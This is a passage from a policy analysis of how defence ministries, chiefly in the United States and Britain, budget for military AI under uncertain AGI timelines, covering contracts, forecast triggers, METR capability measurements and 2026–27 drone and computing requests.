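A staged contract divides a project into steps and lets the ministry stop after each one, as the US Army did when it paid three teams to develop rival guidance systems for the Javelin. If the ministry is never willing to stop, the stages only add paperwork. Bowne concluded that AI companies prefer flexible agreements that can be revised repeatedly to ones with fixed requirements. His thesis recommends more use of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many of the Pentagon's normal procurement rules.

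A ministry can reserve computing by paying a supplier a fee for the right to use its machines when needed. Suppose the fee is 1 a year, and a sudden need for computing would cost 10 with a reservation and 25 without. The reservation would save 15, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a need is above about 7 per cent. But a supplier can sell the same spare capacity to several customers, who may all need it in the same week. The contract should therefore name particular machines, and the ministry should occasionally use them without notice to check that they are available. For secret work, the machines must also be in a building that already has security approval.

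Modular design separates the parts that age at different speeds. A ship with spare electrical power, cooling and space, and published standards for connecting new computers and sensors, can adopt more of the later advances in AI without a costly rebuild. The spare capacity costs money even if nobody uses it, and the connection standards may become obsolete. Modules also save little time if officials must approve the whole ship again whenever a computer changes.

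The number of drones a force should stockpile depends on how fast its factories can expand. If it needs *D* drones within *W* months of a warning, and a factory takes *d* months to reach its full output of *r* a month, the stock should be about *D* − *r*(*W* − *d*), ignoring what the factory makes while expanding. A force that needs 12,000 drones within six months should stock 6,000 if the factory can make 1,000 a month immediately, or 9,000 if it takes three months to reach that rate. Much of the money should therefore go on shortening *d* by storing motors, batteries and explosives, since a factory can't expand without parts.

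These rights are of little use if the ministry has no money to exercise them. In the United States, the Pentagon generally needs congressional committees to agree before it moves large sums between programmes. A legislature could approve a reserve in advance and list the purposes it may serve. Officials will be tempted to spend the reserve on ordinary cost overruns, so the reserve needs a rule against that and public accounts of every withdrawal.

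### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with countermeasures to new weapons. It draws on nuclear strategy, in which a force "rides out" an attack by surviving it and still being able to respond. When missile submarines made this possible for both superpowers, neither had much to gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller think it is dangerous to believe that the first state to reach AGI will gain an enormous and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Their strategy therefore puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning. It would also keep American leaders' options open for longer.

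Another proposal is to deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking. Rideout avoids the timing problem because the defender doesn't have to act before its rival reaches AGI.

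A budget for Rideout would differ from one for winning in roughly these ways:

| Purchase | Rideout | Winning the race |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Dispersed sites that can take over from one another | The largest possible sites for training new models |
| Models | Access to several, with fallbacks | A national programme to train the best one |
| Intelligence | An adversary's new military uses of AI | How close rivals are to AGI |
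| Weapons | Countermeasures and forces that are hard to disable | New weapons that exploit a lead in AI |
| If AGI comes late | Most purchases are still useful | Many chips and models are obsolete |

Winning would also cost far more. In the exercises by Predd and colleagues, China's imaginary AGI programme cost $200 billion, about fifteen times the Pentagon's entire AI and autonomy request for fiscal 2026. But rideout would cost money too. An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "relatively low-cost" without showing that it is, even though the strategy includes hardened infrastructure, duplicate facilities and two new bodies (a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI). The review also doubts that new agencies would make the government faster.

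The most serious objection is that AGI might improve itself so quickly that a country which survived the first shock would still fall too far behind to catch up. Backup networks would not help much against an adversary whose technology was decades ahead. A planner who thinks this likely has a reason to fund the race to AGI as well, even though a defence budget has little influence on who wins it.

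The two strategies also overlap. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy, since a country must endure to benefit from its lead. Most purchases marked "fund now" would appear in both budgets. A ministry could buy those first and leave the question of whether to race to the government as a whole, which would have to pay for a national AGI programme.

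### Setting triggers

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that causes a plan or budget to be revised. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people later dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Yet a trigger that only leads to another discussion may achieve nothing. One compromise is to release a small sum automatically and require ministers to decide on a larger sum within, say, 60 days.

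Someone outside the AI companies has to monitor their progress, because the companies have the best information about it but also have commercial reasons to keep it private. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Pentagon designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the standards for testing frontier AI. Whoever does the monitoring should not run a programme whose funding depends on the result. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

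A ministry's list might look like this:

| What to measure | Who watches | Money released at once | Larger decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software projects AI completes alone | National AI testing institute | Urgent cyber repairs | Bring forward backup networks |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Outside assessors with access to companies | Computing reservations | Revise every plan that assumes a late arrival |
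| Whether sensors can track a quiet submarine for a week | Naval laboratory | Research on countermeasures | Stop or continue the next batch of boats |
| A supplier restricting or withdrawing its model | Contract office | Switching to the second supplier | Buy more computing of the ministry's own |

False alarms will be common if the event is rare. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is about to arrive early, and a trigger goes off 90 per cent of the time when early arrival is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. After one alarm, the chance of early arrival is a third. If a second, independent trigger with the same accuracy also goes off, the chance rises to 69 per cent. In the earlier pilot example, full commitment became the cheapest option at about 53 per cent, so one alarm would justify a pilot and two would justify the full programme.

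Both alarms go off in only 81 per cent of real cases, so a ministry that waits for both will miss the other 19 per cent. The money released after one alarm should therefore buy things that would still be worth having if the alarm was false. The two triggers must also be independent, because two scores that rely on the same test, or on the same company's figures, provide little more evidence than one.

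### Whether RAND's triggers have gone off

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise their assumption that advanced AI will arrive late: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither seemed imminent to most planners when the study came out in early 2026, but by November AI was close to both.

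The evidence on software comes from METR, which measures time horizons. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach two working weeks in about March 2027 and four in about June.

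AI time horizons have grown faster than one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a ministry with a trigger at 40 hours could not have told whether AI had reached it.

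Several researchers have examined how far such readings can be wrong:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent however he did the analysis. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the estimates of how long people take were systematically wrong.
- METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that one correction might lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction was possible.
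- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so models passed through that range easily. Outside it, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need.

If the November horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. AI may already have passed the two-week mark, or may not reach it until about July 2027. For most budgets, a difference of eight months matters less than the horizon's steady doubling.

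The wording of the trigger is more open to dispute. METR's usual horizon requires success only half the time, while a ministry might want a project to succeed nine times out of ten. Real projects also involve deciding what to build. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. On a strict reading, then, AI hasn't yet met the software trigger, though it is very close for well-specified work with checkable results.

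METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

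The trigger concerns the share of research that AI does, and these speed figures can be used to calculate a minimum for that share. Eighty per cent of a 0.9-fold increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make research about 1.72 times as fast. If progress is proportional to the work done, AI must have taken over at least 1 − 1/1.72, or 42 per cent, of the work people used to do (29 to 59 per cent across the confidence interval). This minimum assumes AI does its part instantly. If it works five times as fast as people, the share is 52 per cent. The share would also be higher if each extra hour of research brings less progress than the one before.

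Anthropic may already have passed the halfway mark, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Whether models have crossed a company's own warning threshold can also be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A defence ministry with cleared staff could ask to see the evidence that METR couldn't publish.

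Opinions differ on what would follow if AI had passed the mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself, and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. But he is only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow, since a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow it down. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace, though the measured speed-up makes this less likely at Anthropic.

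The evidence is strong enough for a ministry to start reviewing every plan that assumes advanced AI will arrive late, even before either trigger has indisputably been met. Under the table of spending lines, the review would bring forward spending on backup networks, testing and computing reservations. The review alone would not justify cancelling a ship, because neither trigger measures how AI affects the ability to find ships.

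### Choices for a smaller power

Most countries will buy frontier AI from abroad, so they won't have advanced AI until a foreign company has built it and both the company and its government allow its export. They may therefore get AGI later than forecasts of its first appearance suggest, and a better-supplied adversary may threaten them before they have it themselves.

Bego distinguishes a race to build the most advanced AI from races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two, especially if attention shifts to cheaper, "good enough" models. A small ministry should therefore spend a larger share of its AI budget on data, staff and testing, and almost nothing on training general models. It could share general testing with allies but would need its own testers for its equipment, languages and terrain.

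Access contracts matter more to a smaller power, and they are also less secure. If the Pentagon struggled to replace one American supplier, a country with less money and no legal power over the supplier would probably fare worse. Signing with three companies from the same country protects it against a commercial dispute but not against an export ban. A smaller power therefore also needs a model it can run on its own machines, even if that model is less capable. It should buy, rather than reserve, enough computing chips now to keep essential work going, because it could lose a reservation in a foreign data centre in the same crisis.

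Complete independence would be much more expensive. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid AI progress will frustrate ambitions for strategic autonomy. Bego also warns that separate national systems may not work together, which is a serious problem for a country that expects to fight alongside allies. A small navy might use an ally's targeting system for joint operations and keep a simpler one of its own to defend its coast.

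A small force has fewer programmes, so it also has less room for mistakes. It may be able to afford only one class of warship, so it can't keep a mix of designs for different futures. It could instead join an ally's production line with an option to buy more, and spend the savings on drones that a local factory can modify. Its triggers would include changes in its suppliers' terms and in their governments' export rules, which it can watch without measuring AI.

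## What the United States and the United Kingdom have funded

The United States can take much larger risks on AI than a small navy can. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, including more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them. Britain's four-year plan, published in June, includes far less for AI. Ministers can promise an AI revolution without funding it, so their budgets are better evidence than their promises of what they expect and when.

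### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The Pentagon strategy he signed (Department of War, 2026) sets out seven priority projects. They include the GenAI.mil portal, agents for office work, better simulations, and agents that help with tasks ranging from planning a campaign to striking a target. Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration.

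Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk and applied the same rule to all seven projects. Speed is probably worth some errors in an office tool whose drafts people check, but the same errors could kill people if an agent helps choose targets. Congress had been more careful a few weeks earlier. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy law, which covers security standards for AI contractors, requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

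The strategy also requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. The 203 days it took to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil were counted from a different event, but the Pentagon has still been far slower than the 30-day target. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive the department's own rules to speed up adoption, but not requirements set by Congress in law.

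Hegseth's rule for funding these projects is close to pure adoption-led budgeting. He told the AI office to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and said that future funding would depend mainly on those measurements. Use is much easier to count than the effect on a mission, so it may come to outweigh that effect in funding decisions, which would favour popular chatbots over a targeting aid with 40 operators. The rule could also leave too little money for work that has no users of its own, such as preparing data, although the strategy separately orders the services to list their data and promises substantial spending on computing.

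The public text doesn't mention AGI. Hegseth expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade, but he told units to redesign their work as if current AI had existed when they first designed it. This is a plan to adopt today's AI quickly and keep replacing it with newer models. The only forecast it requires is that models will keep improving.

### What the June memorandum added

President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial AI, assurance and accountability.

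Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Trump therefore required something that Hegseth had been willing to compromise on five months earlier. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made that an urgent concern.

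Several of the orders would be useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Officials had 90 days to write a computing plan that covers secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems" and a test range for national security uses. They had 120 days to propose standard testing methods, start a training curriculum and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. Agencies must also review their AI policies every year as the technology changes, which is a simple way to keep outdated assumptions out of new budgets.

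But the president can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved. The whole memorandum is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the paragraph on secure computing repeats the condition. Officials could meet the 90-day deadline and still have no money for a data centre.

### The $54.6 billion drone request

The largest AI-related item in the fiscal 2027 request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which, according to Breaking Defense (2026), replaces an earlier drone initiative called Replicator. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The request for the Columbia-class submarine was $16.2 billion, less than a third of that amount.

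The Department of War's budget slides, *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), support the size of the figure. They list $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", divided among logistics, drones that work together, preparing forces, countering enemy systems, and purchases that encourage industry to expand. The slides describe this as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with one year's budget exaggerates the increase. A further $20.6 billion would go to other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including pilotless aircraft that fly alongside fighters.

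The request also included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, of which $46 billion was for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the same total for AI-related investments. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes one part of the plan, a $4.2 billion procurement line that had no funding in the previous two years.

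These sums would make AI a much larger part of the budget. The $58.5 billion is 4 per cent of the $1.45 trillion request, and drones and counter-drone systems are another 5 per cent. If the two categories don't overlap, together they make up about 9 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the AI and autonomy line in the previous year's request. Some of the rise may come from using broader categories, since joint command and control includes networks the Pentagon would need even without AI.

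Most of the new money depended on a separate bill. The Pentagon divided its request into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual spending and $350 billion that it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of the $350 billion under next-generation technology and autonomy. The drone plan and the AI arsenal total $99.6 billion, so they probably account for nearly all of the $102.5 billion.

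The Pentagon largely avoided having to choose between drones and its other programmes by asking for extra money. It did propose cutting some or all of the funding for several programmes, including the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and the E-7A radar aircraft (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but these cuts were too small to pay for DAWG. The choice of bill doesn't prove that officials thought AI unimportant, because they put $43.4 billion for urgently needed missiles in the same bill.

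Requesting $53.6 billion for drones at once makes sense if officials expect to use them within a few years, or want factories that can make newer ones. Drones age quickly, so a planner who expected to need them only in the late 2030s would spend most of the money later. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department made the request because of what it had seen on the battlefield, especially drones fighting drones in Ukraine.

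The $46 billion request for the AI arsenal is harder to interpret. A data centre funded in fiscal 2027 might open around 2030, and chips become obsolete fast. If leaving chips idle for a year is as bad as going a year without the computing, the readiness formula justifies the purchase only if there is at least an even chance of needing it by then. The Pentagon already lacks enough computing for its present AI, so part of the purchase would be justified under any forecast. But the request is more than 200 times the $200 million set aside specifically for AI and automation in the 2026 request, which implies that officials expect either much more capable AI or a rapid increase in the use of existing models.

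### What Congress has offered

By August it was clear that Congress would not provide the money in this form. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) found that none of the three committee bills published by then included any of the $350 billion, and that DAWG stood to lose more than any other programme on its list. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

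The committees that write the annual spending bills did add something for drones:

| Stage | DAWG | Counter-drone task force |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request, fiscal 2027 | up to $54.6bn | part of the wider drone request |
| House appropriators | $1bn | $1.4bn |
| Senate appropriators | $3bn in additional annual money | $2bn in additional annual money |

The House figures come from the House Appropriations Committee and the Senate figures from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Both sets of figures are proposals that Congress had not approved by mid-November. The Senate bill text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) was still a draft on 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

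The House proposal would give DAWG less than 2 per cent of its request, but more than four times what it received in 2026. The Senate's $3 billion would be about thirteen times the 2026 amount. Even without the $350 billion, either proposal would make the group grow faster than almost any military organisation could comfortably manage.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that weapons programmes need steady yearly funding because companies won't build factories for an order that may never be repeated. Programmes funded through reconciliation also get no extension when Congress passes a temporary budget. The committee therefore moved nearly $69 billion that the Pentagon had requested as one-time money into the annual budget, but very little of it went to DAWG.

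They also pointed out that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money. At the same rate, DAWG would have committed about $27 billion of $54.6 billion in its first year, roughly 120 times its 2026 budget. Some of that could have gone quickly on large orders, but the group would still have needed people to write the contracts, test the drones and train the units. The group's capacity to absorb money, rather than any decision by Congress, may have limited useful spending.

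The senators have their own interest in this argument, since their committee controls annual appropriations. One-time money does suit some AI purchases, such as a building or a factory that the ministry pays for once, and it doesn't commit later budgets if AI proves less useful than expected. It is a poor way to pay for model subscriptions, software updates and testers' salaries, which come due every year.

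The Senate's bill adds $47.2 billion for munitions, almost sixteen times what it adds for DAWG. To free money for munitions and other priorities, the senators would pay for a Columbia-class submarine in instalments instead of all at once. They would also spend an extra $350 million on sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to find submarines. The senators could make these choices without a view about AGI. They explained their priorities by saying that the year's military operations had shown how low American munitions stocks were.

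Some members of Congress also tried to protect older equipment. According to Forecast International, two House committees proposed raising the Army's aircraft budget by 27 and 47 per cent above the request, which would have partly reversed the helicopter cuts, while a Senate committee proposed cutting the request by a further 7 per cent. Jobs in members' districts may explain some of this, but helicopters are also useful today. A government that expects AI to make crewed aircraft obsolete has to persuade legislators to give up equipment that still works.

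### Operating accounts and the Iran war

The most important money for everyday AI adoption is in operations and maintenance accounts, which are separate from the drone request. Congress created a dedicated budget category for software as a limited pilot, but commands still buy most of their software from these accounts. As Lackey explains, AI planning tools therefore compete directly with fuel, repairs and exercises for funding.

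The war with Iran made that competition much harder. The war began on 28 February 2026, five months into a fiscal year whose budget had not allowed for it. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller told Congress that operations had cost $29 billion so far, a figure the department acknowledged was incomplete. CSIS later estimated the extra cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. The Navy's most senior officer said the service was already cutting exercises, flying hours and training for recruits.

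Even the lower figure is about 20 times what the Pentagon requested for AI software, integration and dedicated AI in fiscal 2026. A small percentage change in the cost of a war can therefore affect AI adoption more than a decision about the AI budget.

On 24 June the White House asked Congress for an emergency supplement of $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. The defence money included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. The request had no dedicated line for the AI software that Trump had earlier that month ordered agencies to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details of what it would buy. Lackey wants Congress to add an explicit line for AI software.

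Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit. He says he wants the accounts refilled whether the orders go to Onebrief or its competitors. His description of how commands buy software is still useful, but the missing budget line is weaker evidence of a funding gap than it may seem. If Congress paid the $17.3 billion of operating costs, commands would have more left for software, and Lackey notes that emergency requests rarely contain such specific lines.

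The case for a dedicated budget line depends on whether commanders would otherwise make the wrong choice. During a war, a commander who buys spare parts instead of a planning tool may well be right. But if every commander does this every year, nobody builds the skills to use AI. A tool that waits a year for money and then needs a 90-day trial will take about 15 months to finish it, however much the technology improves.

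Use of Maven and GenAI.mil grew rapidly through the war despite the squeeze. Large programmes backed by the Pentagon's leaders may have been better protected from it than tools that individual commands pay for themselves. If so, a ministry that looks only at its best-known programmes will miss the squeeze's effect on those tools.

The problem remained in November, when Rogers said that any reconciliation bill would have to be much smaller and deal with "the hole in the defense budget" left by Venezuela and Iran. The Senate's bill includes $6.1 billion for readiness, including $1.7 billion for an expected shortfall in fuel funding and $1.9 billion that would be flexible. Commands could then spend more of their ordinary budgets on software, though they would not have to.

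### A committee to plan for AGI

Congress has given the Pentagon one task that is explicitly guided by forecasts. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy law created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it jointly. Its other members include the second most senior officer of each service, the comptroller and the head of the AI office.

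AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee has to:

- analyse how AI may develop over several time horizons, including the technologies that could lead to AGI and the infrastructure they would need;
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop ways to counter it;
- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today;
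- estimate the money, people and infrastructure that the Pentagon will need, and set measurable goals to guide its budgets.

This is close to what a forecast-led planner would ask for. The comptroller's membership should help connect the forecasts to funding. But the law doesn't define AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition, and a loose one could move the forecast dates many years earlier. The committee would do better to estimate dates for several specific capabilities, as the submarine example suggests.

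The committee has few resources for such a large task. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and only required it to meet once every three months. It might therefore meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Its members already have demanding jobs and may hand the work to subordinates who can't settle disagreements between the services.

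The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June no public document showed that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which will give outsiders their first good chance to judge the committee's work.

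The timing also limits its influence. A report at the end of January would come too late to shape the fiscal 2028 request, and planning for fiscal 2029 should already have begun by then. The first budget the report could influence from the start is fiscal 2030, for which planning should begin by the autumn of 2027. But the committee expires on 31 December 2027, long before that request reaches Congress. Unless Congress extends it or another office takes over, nobody will be specifically assigned to update its forecasts while officials write the budget.

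In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent reports that the office's programmes and partnerships continue as before and that the term doesn't mark a new technical milestone. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability, so a reader could easily mistake an ordinary software contract for an investment in such a system.

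The change may still make budgets harder to follow. Analysts who search contract descriptions for "AI" could see spending appear to fall if officials start writing "SI" instead. The office's redesigned website also names only its two most senior leaders. In November Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon had failed its ninth audit and doesn't expect to have its accounts in order until 2028.

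### Britain's review and investment plan

Britain began with a review of what its armed forces needed and worked out the funding later. George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general, led the Strategic Defence Review, which the government published in June 2025. The review drew heavily on the war in Ukraine and recommended much more use of AI and autonomy in conventional forces, as well as a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. The government accepted all 62 recommendations.

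The reviewers also wanted the ministry to sign contracts for major platforms within two years, for modular upgrades within one year and for rapid commercial purchases within three months. They wanted at least a tenth of the equipment budget to go to novel technologies. The deadlines would help with AI, but they cover only the time to a contract, and a ship ordered within two years still takes many more to build. The one-tenth rule sets the amount regardless of how well present systems work or what future ones may do. It stops other equipment from crowding out new technology, but could encourage officials to relabel old projects as novel.

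The government published its investment plan on 30 June 2026, after promising it for autumn 2025. The plan allocates £298 billion over four years, including £300 million, or £75 million a year, for four named AI projects. More than £5 billion, about 17 times as much, is for drones and other uncrewed systems. That is up from the roughly £4 billion the government promised when it published the review, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same period.

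As a share of planned spending, the British emphasis on uncrewed systems is similar to the American one, and much closer to it than the original requests suggest. If Congress funded the Pentagon's $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems and the Senate's $3 billion for DAWG, the total would be about 2.1 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget. Britain's £5.3 billion for uncrewed systems and named AI projects is about 1.8 per cent of its plan. The comparison is rough because the American figure includes counter-drone weapons and covers only one year.

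Digital spending is a better guide to when Britain expects to be ready. At least £17 billion is earmarked for digital networks and targeting between 2030 and 2035, or about £3.4 billion a year. Networks take roughly two to five years to deliver, so money first spent in 2030 would produce usable ones between 2032 and 2035. That would be early enough on the adjusted expert forecasts, which give AGI only a 20 per cent chance by 2039, but late if the forecasters who expect AGI around 2030 are right. The targeting web should provide an earlier start, but only if it is delivered on time.

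Britain's best provision for AI that doesn't yet exist may be the central contingency in its defence budget, which isn't assigned to any project. If the contingency reaches the planned 5 per cent of the budget by 2035, it will hold about £3.7 billion a year at the plan's average level of spending, or about fifty times the yearly spending on the named AI projects. The ministry could spend it on secure computing if AI improved quickly, or on ships and missiles if it didn't.

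Most of the increase comes late, so this flexibility would help little if a breakthrough came in 2028. Cost overruns on submarines or aircraft could also use up the contingency before any AI trigger was reached. A new government can redirect this money more easily than any other part of the plan, because nobody has signed contracts for it.

### What seems to drive each budget

Recent wars explain more of the new spending in both countries than forecasts of AGI do. American and British officials cite Ukraine as a reason to buy drones, and the Senate added munitions because of shortages that the Iran war exposed. This is a form of adoption-led budgeting, though the evidence comes from other countries' armed forces as well as their own.

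| Spending or policy | Most likely driver | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US drone request | Ukraine and competition with China | How much would go to factories rather than stock |
| US sovereign AI arsenal | A present shortage of computing and expected growth in AI | How much officials expect from future models |
| US priority AI projects | Adoption, through measures of use and mission effect | Whether counts of users will crowd out better measures |
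| Section 1535 committee | Forecasts and rivals | Whether anybody will connect it with the budget |
| British uncrewed systems | Ukraine | How much AI the equipment will contain |
| British contingency | General uncertainty about threats and technology | Whether overruns will use it up |

The American request for computing comes closest to forecast-led budgeting, but Congress had not agreed to the one-time money it relies on. The United States has published no forecast to support this ambitious spending, and the committee that is supposed to make forecasts has no budget of its own.

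Competition with China is the hardest motive to measure. Hegseth described military AI as a race, and Congress told the steering committee to study adversaries' pursuit of AGI. But China's published defence budget has no separate figure for AI, so nobody can check from official documents whether the United States is spending more or less. American planners who can't observe China's spending may respond to announcements and rumours instead. Better intelligence on what Chinese units can do would be a sounder guide than an estimate of China's spending.

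In 2020 the Australian government abandoned its assumption that it would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack, almost the reverse of Britain's decision in 1919. That judgement concerned war, not AI, but it affects what an AI budget should contain. A country that expects little warning has more reason to buy drones and data systems that work soon, less reason to wait for a better model, and less time to fix mistakes.

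The steering committee's report, due at the end of January 2027, and the fiscal 2028 request, which would normally follow in February, should make the United States' motives easier to separate. If officials ask again for secure computing and drone factories, but within the annual budget and with cuts elsewhere to pay for them, that will be much stronger evidence of what they expect than the $54.6 billion request was.
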